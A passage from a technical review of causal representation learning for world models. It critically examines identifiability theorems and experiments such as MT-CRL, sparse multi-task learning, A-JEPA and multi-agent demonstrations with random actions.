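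In the theoretical example, two labels $Y_a$ and $Y_b$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and each has its own noisy feature. Unless the labels agree exactly half the time, the best classifier for $Y_a$ also uses the feature of $Y_b$. Suppose each feature equals its label plus noise of variance 1, and the labels agree in 90 per cent of cases. The log-odds of $Y_a$ are then $2F_a$ plus a term that increases with $F_b$ towards $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so a large value of $F_b$ counts about as much as $F_a = 1.1$. If the same classifier is applied to data where the labels agree in only 10 per cent of cases, this term has the wrong sign.

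In a transition model, this danger arises mainly when the inputs are noisy or incomplete, or when there is little data.

Hu and colleagues tested this on images of two digits side by side, with one task to classify the left digit and another to classify the right. The correlation between the digits differed between the training and validation data. A model trained on both tasks reached 98.7 per cent accuracy in training and 84.6 per cent in validation, compared with 98.1 and 87.4 per cent for models trained on one task each. The digit irrelevant to the task accounted for 33 per cent of the shared model's total sensitivity to the inputs, compared with 26 per cent for single-task models. The shared model fitted its training data at least as well, so difficulty in training cannot explain its lower validation accuracy.

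Their remedy, MT-CRL, splits the encoder into modules $\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_K$ and gives each task its own weights on them:

$$\hat Y_t = f_t\Big(\sum_i A_{ti}\,\Phi_i(X)\Big).$$

The routing weight $A_{ti}$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much task $t$ uses module $i$. One penalty discourages correlation between the modules' outputs. Another makes the routing weights sparse, with an added term so that no module goes unused. The invariance penalty compares the gradients of each task's error $R^e_t$ with respect to its routing weights across environments:

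$$\sum_t \sum_e \frac{1}{|E|} \left\lVert \nabla_{A_t} R^e_t - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e'} \nabla_{A_t} R^{e'}_t \right\rVert^2$$

where $|E|$ is the number of environments. IRM asks for each gradient to be zero, whereas this penalty only asks them to be equal. It also holds the predictors $f_t$ fixed, so that a flexible predictor cannot satisfy it without any change to the routing.

MT-CRL improved on ordinary multi-task training by an average of 5.5 per cent across five data sets of images and film ratings. Without the invariance penalty the improvement was 3.0 per cent, so the penalty accounted for a little under half the gain. The improvement was 1.4 per cent for IRM and 3.5 per cent for the best methods that only resolve conflicts between the tasks' gradients. The two environments were the training and validation sets, and the rival methods were also trained on the validation data to keep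 the comparison fair.

The digit images give the clearest evidence on whether the routing is causal, because the right answer is known, and each module came to respond to only one side of the image. For film ratings, Hu and colleagues found that ordinary training had predicted ratings of children's films with a module that responded to title words such as "strip" and "die". With MT-CRL, more plausible words took their place. This evidence comes from inspecting one case, and they acknowledge that existing data sets don't record how the correlations between tasks change. None of the data sets involves actions or next states.

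### World models with separate components

Wang and Huang apply the idea of separate modules to robots that receive instructions such as "pull puck". Their world model, WM3C, divides the hidden state into components, each tied to one part of the instruction. With a verb and an object there are two components, and each has its own transition model:

$$c_{i,t} \sim p(c_{i,t} \mid l_i, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

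where $l_i$ is the word for component $i$. Each component can depend on the whole previous state, but only its own word affects it directly. A robot that has trained on "pick-place ball" and "pull puck" should then need little practice for "pick-place puck". Further training terms strengthen the link between each component and its word and weaken its links with the other words.

On simulated data with known hidden states, the estimated components explained 91 to 95 per cent of the variance of the true components they were meant to match, and at most 12 per cent of the variance of the others. Wang and Huang also prove that the data determine the components up to an invertible transformation, under conditions that include enough different words for each component. This is the only model compared here whose separate components were checked directly against the true ones.

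The robot experiments used 18 training tasks and nine test tasks, seven of which recombined familiar words. On those seven, WM3C generally adapted with higher success rates than DreamerV3, a standard world model that could change all its parameters. Results were mixed on the two tasks with an unfamiliar word. However, adapting WM3C required retraining its transition model, its policy, and the network that infers the hidden state. The frozen parts were mainly those that translate between images and features. The results therefore show that the features were reusable, but not whether any learned transition mechanism would have worked unchanged in a new combination.

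Wang and Huang give some evidence about what the components represent. When they altered the verb component, the end of the robot's arm disappeared from the reconstructed image while the object stayed the same. Altering the object component changed the object but not the arm. They acknowledge that practical applications may not meet all the conditions of their theorem.

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*, study agents that receive observations one to five steps late, with a delay that varies at random. Their model, CausalDreamer, estimates which of the last $K$ actions matters for the current change:

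$$\bar a_{t-1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w^{(k)}_t a_{t-k}.$$

A small network computes the weights $w_t$ from the previous hidden state. A penalty concentrates them on a single action, which is sensible because averaging a left push and a right push gives an action that was never taken. The model also divides each observation into nodes, such as position and velocity, which exchange messages. Zhao and colleagues interpret the message strengths as the edges of an implicit causal graph.

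The equations give little support to this interpretation. Messages pass between nodes within a single time step, when the model uses a new observation to correct its estimate of the current state. To predict the next state, the model averages all the nodes into one vector, and every node's prediction depends on that vector. A strong message from node $j$ to node $i$ therefore means that $j$ is informative about the current state of $i$, which could be true if both were effects of one cause. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the learned graph with a true one. Dividing the observation into arbitrary chunks worked about as well as dividing it into meaningful variables, while grouping the variables by joint did worse.

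On eight simulated control tasks, the model generally earned higher rewards than DreamerV3 and two other methods, with and without delays. Replacing the message passing with an ordinary network lowered its results on most tasks. In the transfer tests, a model trained on one task, such as walking, provided the starting weights for another, such as running. Learning was usually faster than from scratch, particularly when the new task was harder. But the two tasks had the same body and physics and differed only in their goals, and no part of the model was frozen. The tests also did not include a DreamerV3 model pretrained on the earlier task, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the graph and how much any pretrained world model would have provided.

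## Recovering hidden state variables from many tasks

A new mass changes only one of the sled's equations if the state is stored as position $x$ and velocity $v$, but it changes both if the state is stored as two mixtures of $x$ and $v$. A designer who can measure position and velocity can store them directly. With camera images, the encoder has to extract them from the pixels, and a low prediction error doesn't guarantee that it has done so.

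### Why good predictions are not enough

Suppose position and velocity are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1 across a set of images. One encoder outputs $x$ and $v$, and another outputs the same pair rotated by 45 degrees:

$$p = \frac{x+v}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad q = \frac{v-x}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The rotated features are also independent with variance 1, so $(p, q)$ has the same distribution as $(x, v)$. A decoder that undoes the rotation produces the same images. A transition model can use either pair, because the next position $x + v$ equals $\sqrt 2\,p$. This law even looks simpler with the rotated features, since the next position depends on one feature instead of two.

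Any other angle works too, and the same problem arises when the hidden variables aren't Gaussian. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) restate a classic argument for this in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* An invertible map first turns the variables into independent standard Gaussians. A rotation mixes these, and the inverse of the first map then restores the original distribution. The new variables are mixtures of the old ones, but they fit the images equally well, however many images there are.

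Hidden variables are identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, determine them up to harmless changes such as a different order or different units. Kori and Russo argue that exact recovery is rarely the right goal for a world model. For example, two models of a table may store the red and blue blocks in opposite slots and still lead to the same decisions, as long as the actions are relabelled to match. Rotating the hidden variables is also harmless to a planner while the system stays the same, but it becomes a problem when a single mechanism changes or when someone asks what would happen if only the velocity were different.

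Data from a second task can rule out the rotation. If $x$ and $v$ are still independent in the second task but $v$ has variance 4, then $p$ and $q$ have a correlation of 0.6 there. Of all the linear mixtures, only reordered and rescaled versions of $x$ and $v$ are independent in both tasks. This solution requires the true variables to be independent, and position and velocity rarely are when someone is steering.

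### Recovering the part that stays the same

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, start from a more general kind of knowledge. The learner has several data sets and knows which of them agree about some subset $A$ of the hidden variables. The agreement can take several forms:

- two photographs of one scene share the exact values of some variables;
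- two environments that differ by an intervention on one variable share the distributions of all variables that it does not influence;
- two versions of a time step share the transition law of the variables that an action left alone;
- two prediction tasks depend on some of the same variables.

Yao and colleagues show that 30 earlier results are special cases of one theorem. The theorem places two constraints on the features $\hat z_A$ that the encoder reserves for the invariant variables $z_A$:

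$$\iota(\hat z_A^{\,k}) = \iota(\hat z_A^{\,k'}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(z_A;\hat z_A^{\,k}) = H(z_A).$$

Here $k$ and $k'$ are two of the data sets that share a property, such as a value or a distribution, and $\iota$ extracts that property. The second constraint requires the features to keep all the information about $z_A$, where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. Either constraint is easy to meet alone, since constant features meet the first and a complete copy of the image meets the second.

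Together, the constraints ensure that $\hat z_A = h(z_A)$ for some smooth, invertible function $h$, so the features contain all the information about the invariant variables and none about the others. But the theorem recovers the invariant variables only as a block. If the sled's position and the brightness of a lamp both have the same distribution in two environments, the encoder may return any invertible mixture of the two. Separating them requires another pair of data sets in which only one of them has the same distribution.

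The theorem also makes the strong assumption that any feature that depends on a variable outside $A$ breaks the invariance. The two original sled environments violate this assumption if invariance means equal error, because the rule $F + \tfrac{2}{3}G$ uses the flag and still has the same error in both. The assumption rules out the coincidences that make IRM need so many environments.

The variables that vary across tasks are generally not recovered. If the first feature is the position $x$, the second can be $v + x^2$ instead of $v$, since the pair still contains all the information and the second feature is unconstrained. Yao and colleagues show that recovery becomes possible if the encoder loses no information and the varying variables are independent of the invariant ones. Independence is hard to satisfy in transition models, because the variables that differ most between tasks are often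 the ones the agent controls, and these usually depend on the rest of the state.

One of their experiments tests whether the invariance must come from a real intervention. They simulated a causal chain $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$ and mixed the three variables with a neural network. In the second data set, they replaced $z_2$ with values from another distribution but kept $z_3$ dependent on the original $z_2$. This makes no causal sense, because it removes the effect of $z_2$ on $z_3$, but it leaves the distributions of $z_1$ and $z_3$ unchanged. An encoder trained to match these distributions explained 86 and 87 per cent of the variance of $z_1$ and $z_3$, and retained only 7 per cent of the variance of $z_2$.

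The method thus finds variables by their stability, whatever the reason for it. Finding the causal arrows between them is a separate problem, and Yao and colleagues note that it often requires interventions or other causal assumptions.

They also applied V-REx, the penalty on unequal errors, to videos of ants, treating each video as an environment. They wanted to detect grooming in each frame and then estimate how exposure to a chemical changed it. When only some of the videos were labelled, pooled training gave an estimate whose bias was as large as the effect itself. A moderate penalty reduced the bias to 20 per cent of the effect, but stronger penalties eventually made the predictions worse. The penalty can therefore be useful, but the data set does not record the true hidden variables, so the features cannot be compared with them.

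### Robust predictions without the true variables

ICP and IRM look for a rule that predicts a target equally well under many interventions. In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) ask whether such a rule reveals the hidden causes. They make the problem as easy as possible for the learner by assuming unlimited data and an experimenter who can set all the hidden causes $Z$ of a target $Y$ to any values. The learner receives observations $X = g(Z)$, where $g$ is unknown but loses no information. It chooses an encoder and a final predictor that minimise the largest error over all these interventions.

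The resulting prediction rule is unique for all observations that can occur. If a rule differed from the true mechanism at some setting of the causes, the experimenter could choose that setting, and the rule's error would exceed the variance of the noise. But only the encoder and predictor together are unique. For any invertible map $\Psi$, the encoder can apply $\Psi$ to the true causes and the predictor $f$ can undo it:

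$$f \circ g^{-1} = \left(f \circ \Psi^{-1}\right) \circ \left(\Psi \circ g^{-1}\right).$$

A model can therefore predict perfectly under every intervention without representing the causes separately, so robust predictions are not evidence that it does.

Requiring the final predictor to be linear hardly helps. Bing and colleagues give the counterexample

$$\Psi(z) = (z_1, z_2^3, \dots, z_d^3)$$

for a target that depends only on $z_1$. The predictor stays linear, although the encoder has distorted every other variable. When the target depends on several variables, a rotation reduces the problem to this case. For the sled's next position $x + v$, an encoder could output $x + v$ and $(v - x)^3$. The prediction would be linear and correct under every intervention, but neither feature would be the position or the velocity. One target constrains one direction in the space of hidden variables and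 leaves the other $d-1$ free.

A target with at least as many coordinates as there are hidden variables could constrain all the directions, but Bing and colleagues point out that recovery would then not rely on invariance at all. A transition model seems to have such a target, since it predicts the whole next state. However, if the next state is also made of learned features, a rotation of the features rotates the target with them. If $s' = As$, the rotated features $\tilde s = Rs$ follow

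$$\tilde s' = RAR^{-1}\tilde s,$$

which is equally linear and accurate. The extra constraints have to come from targets that the encoder cannot change.

Their analysis also assumes infinitely many environments. With a finite number, the prediction rule has to extrapolate, and nonlinear extrapolation is unreliable without strong assumptions. Bing and colleagues suggest first studying linear mixtures of the hidden variables, with further assumptions such as sparsity.

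### Tasks that each depend on few variables

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) obtains the extra constraints from many supervised tasks. The tasks share an encoder, but each has its own linear predictor, unlike in IRM. The main assumption is that each task needs only a few of the hidden variables.

Suppose one task is to report the sled's position and another is to report its velocity. Each task needs only one feature if the encoder outputs $x$ and $v$, but two if it outputs the rotated features $p$ and $q$. Penalising the number of features per task therefore favours the unrotated encoder. Without the penalty, maximum likelihood has no preference between them, because every invertible linear mixture of $x$ and $v$ gives the same predictions.

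Training has two levels:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(\hat W_t, \phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W_t \in \arg\min_{W}\ L_t(W,\phi) + \lambda \sum_j \lVert W_{:j} \rVert.$$

$L_t(W,\phi)$ is the average loss in task $t$ when the weights $W$ act on the features from the encoder $\phi$, and $W_{:j}$ are the weights on feature $j$. The penalty sets the weights on unneeded features to exactly zero. Lachapelle and colleagues also normalise the features. Otherwise the encoder could enlarge the features and the weights could shrink to match, which would lower the penalty without setting any weights to zero.

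Their theorem replaces the penalty with a strict limit, under which each task may use no more features than it truly needs. It assumes infinitely many tasks, which must be diverse in three ways:

- together, the tasks' weights span every direction in the space of hidden variables, and so do the values of the variables themselves;
- among tasks that use the same variables, the weights vary so freely that no fixed linear relation between them holds with positive probability;
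- for every variable, the tasks that ignore it make use of all the others between them.

Under these conditions, the encoder recovers each hidden variable up to order and scale. The variables can be correlated, whereas the argument for position and velocity required independence.

The first condition ensures that the learned features are at worst a linear mixture of the true variables. A task's weight on a learned feature is then a combination of its weights on the true variables. Since those weights vary freely, the combination is zero only if the task uses none of the variables involved. Mixing therefore never reduces the number of features that tasks use, and the third condition ensures that every real mixture increases it.

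If every task that uses velocity also uses position, the third condition fails. The encoder can then store $x + v$ instead of $v$, because

$$w_1 x + w_2 v = (w_1 - w_2)\,x + w_2\,(x+v)$$

still needs two features. Tasks that use only position would still need one. The encoder would recover the position but not the velocity.

The third condition soon holds when tasks are chosen at random. Lachapelle and colleagues show that if each of $m$ variables appears in a task independently with probability $p$, the probability that the condition still fails after $T$ tasks is at most $m(m-1)(1-p(1-p))^T$. For six variables and $p = 1/2$, this bound is about half a per cent after 30 tasks.

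The second condition is stricter, because no finite list of tasks satisfies it. Lachapelle and colleagues give a counterexample with three tasks whose targets are $z_1 + z_2$, $z_1 + z_3$ and $z_2 + z_3$. They construct an encoder that mixes all three variables while each task still uses two features. A simpler encoder outputs the three sums themselves, so each task needs only one feature, which is sparser than the true representation. More generally, when there are few tasks, the encoder can learn the tasks' targets instead of the underlying variables.

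Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated images of coloured objects in a room. Six variables, including the object's shape, size and colour, determined each image. Every task had 50 examples and a target that combined a random subset of the variables. They generated new tasks throughout training. At suitable penalty strengths, the learned features correlated strongly with the true variables, even when the variables were highly correlated with one another. A method that assumed independent variables did much worse in that case.

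How to choose the penalty strength remains unsolved. The true variables were available for comparison here but are not in practice, and prediction error on held-out data cannot distinguish the true variables from a mixture of them.

Having the right variables can also reduce the data needed for a new task. In a simulation with 100 variables, of which 5 mattered, sparse regression on the true variables explained more than half of the target's variance after 25 examples, while sparse regression on a rotated version of them explained almost none. Regression on the true variables reached its best accuracy after 50 examples, compared with 150 for the rotated version. The advantage shrank when 80 of the variables mattered, and it disappeared with a penalty that does not favour sparse weights.

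On miniImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs from few examples, sparse predictors matched the accuracy of dense ones at a sparsity of about 30 per cent. Like the ant videos, miniImageNet has no known true variables to compare the features with.

### Tasks with simple solutions

Zhang, Chen and Chen drop the assumption of linear predictors and rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. They treat all variables as bits with values $-1$ and $1$, on the grounds that computers store everything as bits. Every function of such bits has a unique expression as a sum of products. For example, the larger of two bits is

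$$\max(z_1,z_2) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2 - \tfrac12 z_1z_2.$$

The degree of a function is the largest number of bits it multiplies together, which is two here. The degree of an encoder with several outputs is the sum of the outputs' degrees. The total degree of a model is the degree of its encoder plus the degrees of the functions that use the features. Zhang and colleagues assume that training finds the model with the lowest total degree.

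With a single task, learning the hidden bits never lowers the total degree. Suppose the observed bits are $o_1 = z_1$ and $o_2 = z_1z_2$, and the target is $z_1 + z_2$. A direct solution is $o_1 + o_1o_2$, which has degree 2. An encoder that outputs $z_1 = o_1$ and $z_2 = o_1o_2$ has total degree 3, and adding the two outputs brings the total to 4. But each further target, such as $z_1 + 2z_2$ or $z_1 + 3z_2$, adds 2 to the total when solved directly and only 1 with the encoder. With four such tasks, the total degree is 8 for the direct solutions and 7 for the encoder solution.

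Having more tasks is not enough to recover the hidden variables if the tasks are completely arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all functions of the hidden bits are equally likely as tasks, every encoder that keeps all the information gives the same average task complexity, because an encoder that makes some tasks simpler makes others more complex.

Recovery becomes possible when simple tasks are more common. In the main theorem, each task is drawn in two steps. The first picks a maximum degree $k$ between 1 and the number of hidden bits, with positive probability for each value. The second picks a random function of degree at most $k$. As the number of tasks grows, the encoder with the lowest total cost recovers every hidden bit up to order and sign.

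This guarantee depends on including tasks of degree one. For yes-or-no targets, the answer to such a task is one of the hidden bits or its opposite, so these tasks almost reveal the bits directly. They can be very rare, but without them the solution may not be unique. With three hidden bits and only tasks drawn with a maximum degree of 2 or 3, the features $z_1$, $z_1z_2$ and $z_1z_3$ are as good a solution as the bits themselves. Zhang and colleagues expect such exceptions to be rare when there are more bits, but they have not proved this.

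### How the architecture changes what a network learns

A network's architecture affects which functions are simple for it. If the architecture ranks functions by degree in the same way as the tasks do, the recovery theorem still holds. Zhang and colleagues prove that for some other rankings, the simplest features are so entangled that recovering a hidden bit requires multiplying several of them.

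The experiments with ten hidden bits used networks with squared activation functions, which make products easy to compute. The tasks were products of at most two, three or four hidden bits. A linear readout recovered the hidden bits from a network's features much more accurately when the network had been trained on 64 tasks than when it had been trained on one. This supports the theorem only in part, because a linear readout works equally well on an invertible linear mixture of the bits. The results were also very sensitive to the activation function.

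A network that prefers low-degree polynomials can learn the wrong function when the training data cover few states. Suppose at most one of three bits is $-1$ in training. In all these states, the product $z_1z_2z_3$ equals $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 - 2$, so the network will learn the linear expression. When two bits are $-1$, that expression gives $-3$, but the product is 1.

Networks made errors of this kind when Zhang and colleagues trained them on states with at most two or three bits equal to $-1$. When given the true hidden bits as inputs, networks trained on the states with at most two such bits predicted accurately in the remaining states. The tasks were simpler in terms of the hidden bits. For instance, one target was a product of three observed bits but only two hidden ones. The experimenters supplied the hidden bits, so this test shows that having them helps, but it doesn't show that a network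 would find them.

The experiment closest to a transition model used balls that fell along a curve or collided. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) received the first 3 of 32 frames and predicted the rest. In the modified version, half of the activation functions in each fully connected layer were replaced with identity and squaring functions. The test sequences had larger and faster balls than the training sequences:

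| Model | Error, falling ball | Error, collision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Modified transformer | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Both models had almost no error on the training data, so a closer fit to that data does not explain why the modified one did better. But the inputs were already the radius and coordinates of each ball, and there were no actions. The result shows that suitable activation functions help a network extrapolate physical laws, but it is little evidence about whether a network can find hidden variables in images.

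### Comparing the assumptions

The results rely on different kinds of variation and leave different ambiguities:

| Work | What varies | What is shared | What is recovered | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | the variables outside the invariant block | a known property of the block | the invariant block | any smooth invertible mixture within the block |
| Bing and colleagues | the values of all hidden causes | the target's mechanism and the map to observations | the prediction rule only | any invertible mixture of the causes |
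| Lachapelle and colleagues | which variables each task uses, and their weights | the encoder | each variable | order and scale |
| Zhang and colleagues | the target functions, with simple ones favoured | the hidden bits and the map to observations | each hidden bit | order and sign |

The stronger guarantees in the last two rows come from stronger assumptions about the tasks. Lachapelle and colleagues assume an unlimited variety of sparse linear tasks. Zhang and colleagues allow nonlinear tasks but assume that training finds the simplest solution, which real networks do only approximately. The theorem of Yao and colleagues doesn't require the tasks to be sparse or simple, but the learner has to know which data sets share an invariance.

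Only the framework of Yao and colleagues covers dynamics. It does so through the case where an action changes the transitions of some variables but not others. The results it draws on for this case require that no variable affects another within the same time step. The other three sets of theorems concern static prediction, and the test with falling and colliding balls is the only one on moving objects that involves predicting the next state.

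The sparse-task method could still help train the encoder of a transition model if the agent has many reward functions that each depend on a few state variables. For example, a reward for reaching a gate depends on position, and a reward for staying below a speed limit depends on velocity. The theorem would apply only if the rewards were linear in the hidden variables, and it would cover only the encoder. Learning the transition law from the recovered variables would still require varied actions with no hidden common cause.

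## Using the agent's own actions as the source of variation

An agent can produce variation through its own actions, so it does not need varied environments supplied from outside. With the action held fixed, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is an ordinary transition law, and a different action gives a different law. Each action can therefore be treated as an environment, with the recorded action as its label.

Without wind, a sled of mass 1 follows $x' = x + v$ and $v' = F$. The law for the next position is the same in steps with a push of 1 as in steps with no push, but the law for the next velocity differs, so the push acts on the velocity and does not change the position's mechanism. As with a change of mass, we can see this only if the encoder stores position and velocity separately.

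This comparison treats the action as an intervention, so it fails when a skilled policy responds to something missing from the data. A good driver brakes early because the road looks icy, and the ice also makes the car skid. If the recorded state omits the ice, a model may learn that braking early causes skids.

Random actions help more when the log records which actions were random. When the person on the ice pushed partly against the wind, regression gave the push a coefficient of 0.6 instead of 1. Suppose the person makes a fraction $\sigma$ of the pushes at random, independently of the wind and with the same variance as before. Regression on all the data then gives $0.6 + 0.4\sigma$, so making a tenth of the pushes random raises the coefficient only to 0.64. If the log records which pushes were random, regression on those alone gives the true value of 1 for any $\sigma$ above zero, although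 a small $\sigma$ leaves few examples.

### Enough different actions to separate the hidden variables

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, use actions to stop an encoder from returning a mixture of the hidden variables. They assume that $d$ hidden variables produce each observation through an invertible map, and that each variable follows

$$s_{t,i} = f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i,\, a_{t-1},\, \varepsilon_{t,i}),$$

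where the parents $\mathrm{PA}_i$ belong to the previous state. The noise terms are independent of one another, of the previous state and of the action. This excludes the icy road from the start, because there the driver's action depends on something that also affects the outcome.

Their model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of network that predicts the features of the next observation instead of its pixels. If $z_t$ stands for the features that the encoder computes at time $t$, training minimises

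$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\phi(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\right] - \lambda H(z_t).$$

The entropy $H$ rewards features that each spread out over their range of 0 to 1, which keeps the encoder from mapping every image to the same point.

A mixture of the hidden variables could still achieve a low loss, so the theorem adds a condition on the actions. For each action, the first and second derivatives of the log-density of each variable's next value, taken with respect to that value, form a vector of $2d$ numbers. There must be $2d+1$ actions for which subtracting one action's vector from each of the others gives $2d$ linearly independent vectors. Each learned feature is then an invertible function of exactly one hidden variable, so the encoder recovers the variables up to order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling.

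The proof takes the difference between the log-probabilities of the same next state under two actions, which cancels the terms that depend only on the encoder. The transition model predicts the features independently of one another given the past, so the mixed derivative of this difference with respect to two distinct features is zero. Rewriting that derivative in terms of the hidden variables gives one linear equation in $2d$ unknowns, half of which measure whether a hidden variable depends on both features. With $2d$ independent equations, all the unknowns must be zero.

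For Gaussian noise, the condition requires the actions to change both the mean and the noise level of every hidden variable, in enough independent ways. The sled has two variables, so it needs five suitable actions. Varying the strength of the push changes only the mean of the velocity, so adding more strengths doesn't meet the condition. If the actions differ only in strength and the noise in position and velocity has equal variance, features rotated by 45 degrees fit the data as well as position and velocity do.

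The condition also fails whenever an action has no effect on some variable's mechanism, as with the sled's position. The theorem therefore does not cover the simplest use of actions, finding the relations that an action leaves unchanged. The framework of Yao and colleagues covers that case but recovers the unchanged variables only as a block.

The entropy term raises a further difficulty. Liu and colleagues state the theorem for $\lambda > 1$ and rely on a solution that reaches the lowest conceivable loss. The features in such a solution are uniformly distributed and independent of one another. If each feature is a function of one hidden variable, the hidden variables must be independent too, so the theorem does not cover correlated ones. At $\lambda = 1$ the proof seems to work without this restriction.

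The practical version, action-modulated JEPA (A-JEPA), predicts a Gaussian for each feature, with a mean and variance that depend on the action. Because the entropy is hard to estimate, A-JEPA replaces it with a contrastive term that penalises the model for giving high probability to features from other transitions in the same batch. The features have a fixed order, and each can depend only on its own previous value and the previous values of features earlier in the order. This excludes systems such as a pendulum, whose angle and angular velocity each affect the other's next value.

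The prediction term has weight $\alpha$ and the contrastive term $1 - \alpha$, so $\lambda$ corresponds roughly to $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. In simulations, the encoder recovered the variables best at $\alpha = 0.51$, where this ratio is 0.96, and did poorly below 0.50, where it exceeds 1. These results fit the problem with the theorem, though the contrastive term only approximates the entropy.

### Tests of A-JEPA

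In the simulated systems, the action stayed fixed within each episode and changed between episodes, so each action setting was an environment in the usual sense. The recovery score is the average rank correlation between each hidden variable and its matching feature, where 1 is perfect. The theorem requires 11 actions for five hidden variables, but the score was already 0.86 with five settings and rose gradually to 0.96 with fifty, with no jump at 11.

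The score dropped when the actions could change only the means or only the variances, as expected from the condition. When Liu and colleagues removed observed coordinates, so that the observations no longer determined the hidden state, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.53. Finding the causal arrows was harder than finding the variables. Even with a recovery score of about 0.96, the F1 score for the arrows, which penalizes both missing and false arrows, reached only about 0.70. Most errors were missing arrows.

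They also compared A-JEPA with two other JEPA models, LeWM and PLDM, on images from four simulated control tasks. A-JEPA had the highest recovery score in all four. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, a nonlinear decoder could reconstruct the true state from PLDM's features almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.989, where 1 is perfect), but PLDM's recovery score was only 0.485 because its features mixed the state variables together. A-JEPA scored 0.865 there in the run that selected the number of features, but only 0.62 in a task where a pusher moves a block by contact. The selection partly used the recovery score, which requires the true states, so someone who doesn't know the true states in a new problem could not tune the model this way.

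On a simulated two-link arm, A-JEPA learned an arrow from the inner joint's feature to the outer joint's. Changing the inner feature also moved the outer link in the decoded image, while changing the outer feature had little effect on the inner link. This result is less convincing than it looks, because the outer link is attached to the inner one and so moves in the image even if the angle of the outer joint stays the same.

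The most ambitious test used RoboNet, a collection of recordings from different robots. Liu and colleagues trained on Baxter, Kuka and WidowX robots and then applied the frozen models to Franka and Sawyer robots. From one encoded image and the subsequent actions, each model predicted features up to 20 steps ahead:

| Robot and horizon | A-JEPA $R^2$ | LeWM $R^2$ | PLDM $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, 1 step | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
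| Franka, 20 steps | 0.91 | 0.01 | −8.73 |
| Sawyer, 1 step | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Sawyer, 20 steps | 0.90 | 0.52 | −13.32 |

A-JEPA's predictions remained far more stable, but the scores compare them with features that the same model computes from the real future images. A feature that records which table the robot stands at, for example, differs between recordings but hardly changes within one, so a model can predict it almost perfectly by predicting no change. The contrastive term also favours such features, because they distinguish the true next image from images in other recordings. The test has no comparison with a no-change prediction or with the robots' measured positions, so it gives little evidence that the model learned a mechanism common to all five robots.

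### Mixing random actions into demonstrations

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) considers hidden intent, a problem that arises when several agents follow a common plan that the data do not record. A-JEPA assumes there is no hidden intent.

Suppose two people push the sled, so that its next velocity is $V' = F_1 + F_2$. They have planned to push with the same force each time, either 1 or −1, equally often. The next velocity is then always twice the first person's push. A model that receives only $F_1$ would estimate the effect of that push at twice its true size, because it would include the partner's contribution.

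The remedy is to average over what the other agents do. If $a^i$ is the action of agent $i$, $a^{-i}$ the actions of all the others and $H$ the recorded history, including the current state, then

$$P(s' \mid do(a^i), H) = \sum_{a^{-i}} P(s' \mid a^i, a^{-i}, H)\, P(a^{-i} \mid H).$$

For a push of 1, the partner's push is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the next velocity is 2 or 0 and averages 1, which is the correct value. The formula requires that, given the history, the plan affects the next state only through the actions. If the two people chose their plan in response to an unrecorded wind, the formula would give the wrong answer.

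It also requires data on what happens when the two people push in opposite directions, which never occurs while both follow the plan. Ghosh therefore collects demonstrations in which each agent sometimes acts at random:

$$P^\sigma(a^i \mid s) = (1-\sigma)\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(a^i \mid s) + \sigma\,\zeta(a^i),$$

where $\zeta$ is a fixed random distribution, for example uniform over the possible actions. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the two people would push in opposite directions in 9.5 per cent of the steps.

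A model that receives everyone's actions does not need the averaging formula. It needs examples of enough combinations of actions. This is also how Ghosh derives a bound on the model's error, which has the form

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{N\sigma}} + \epsilon,$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded transitions, $J$ grows with the size of the problem and $\epsilon$ is error that more data cannot remove. The derivation assumes that every combination of actions has a probability of at least $\sigma$ divided by the number of combinations. In the experiments the agents randomised independently. If $n$ agents all have to depart from the plan at once, the probability is proportional to $\sigma^n$, so the bound is too optimistic when $\sigma$ is small.

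### Random actions or a better causal graph?

The experiments used three simulated settings. In Two-Door, two agents on a grid must open a red door and then a blue one. In Navigation, agents head for their goals without colliding. In Give-way, two agents meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, so one has to wait in a side bay.

Ghosh's method, the implicit causal world model (ICWM), first runs a causal discovery algorithm for time series on the demonstrations. It keeps only arrows from earlier to later times because it assumes that hidden intent links variables only within a time step. It then multiplies each input to the neural network by a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher when the evidence for that input's causal links is stronger. Another model, AWM, is an ordinary network with no graph.

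Ghosh compared 1,240 trained models, each tested on data from an adversarial policy that behaved very differently from the demonstrators. Among comparable models, those with more accurate graphs also predicted better, with a correlation of 0.59 between graph error and prediction error. This correlation is not good evidence that the graph helps, because it was even higher, at 0.69, for AWM, which never received the graph that the algorithm had found in its training data.

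Graph error and prediction error fall together because random actions reduce both. Higher $\sigma$ went with lower graph error (a correlation of −0.75) and lower prediction error (−0.48). With $\sigma$ held fixed, the correlation between the two errors was −0.01. In matched comparisons with AWM, receiving a graph did not significantly improve ICWM, and it made a version of ICWM with memory worse.

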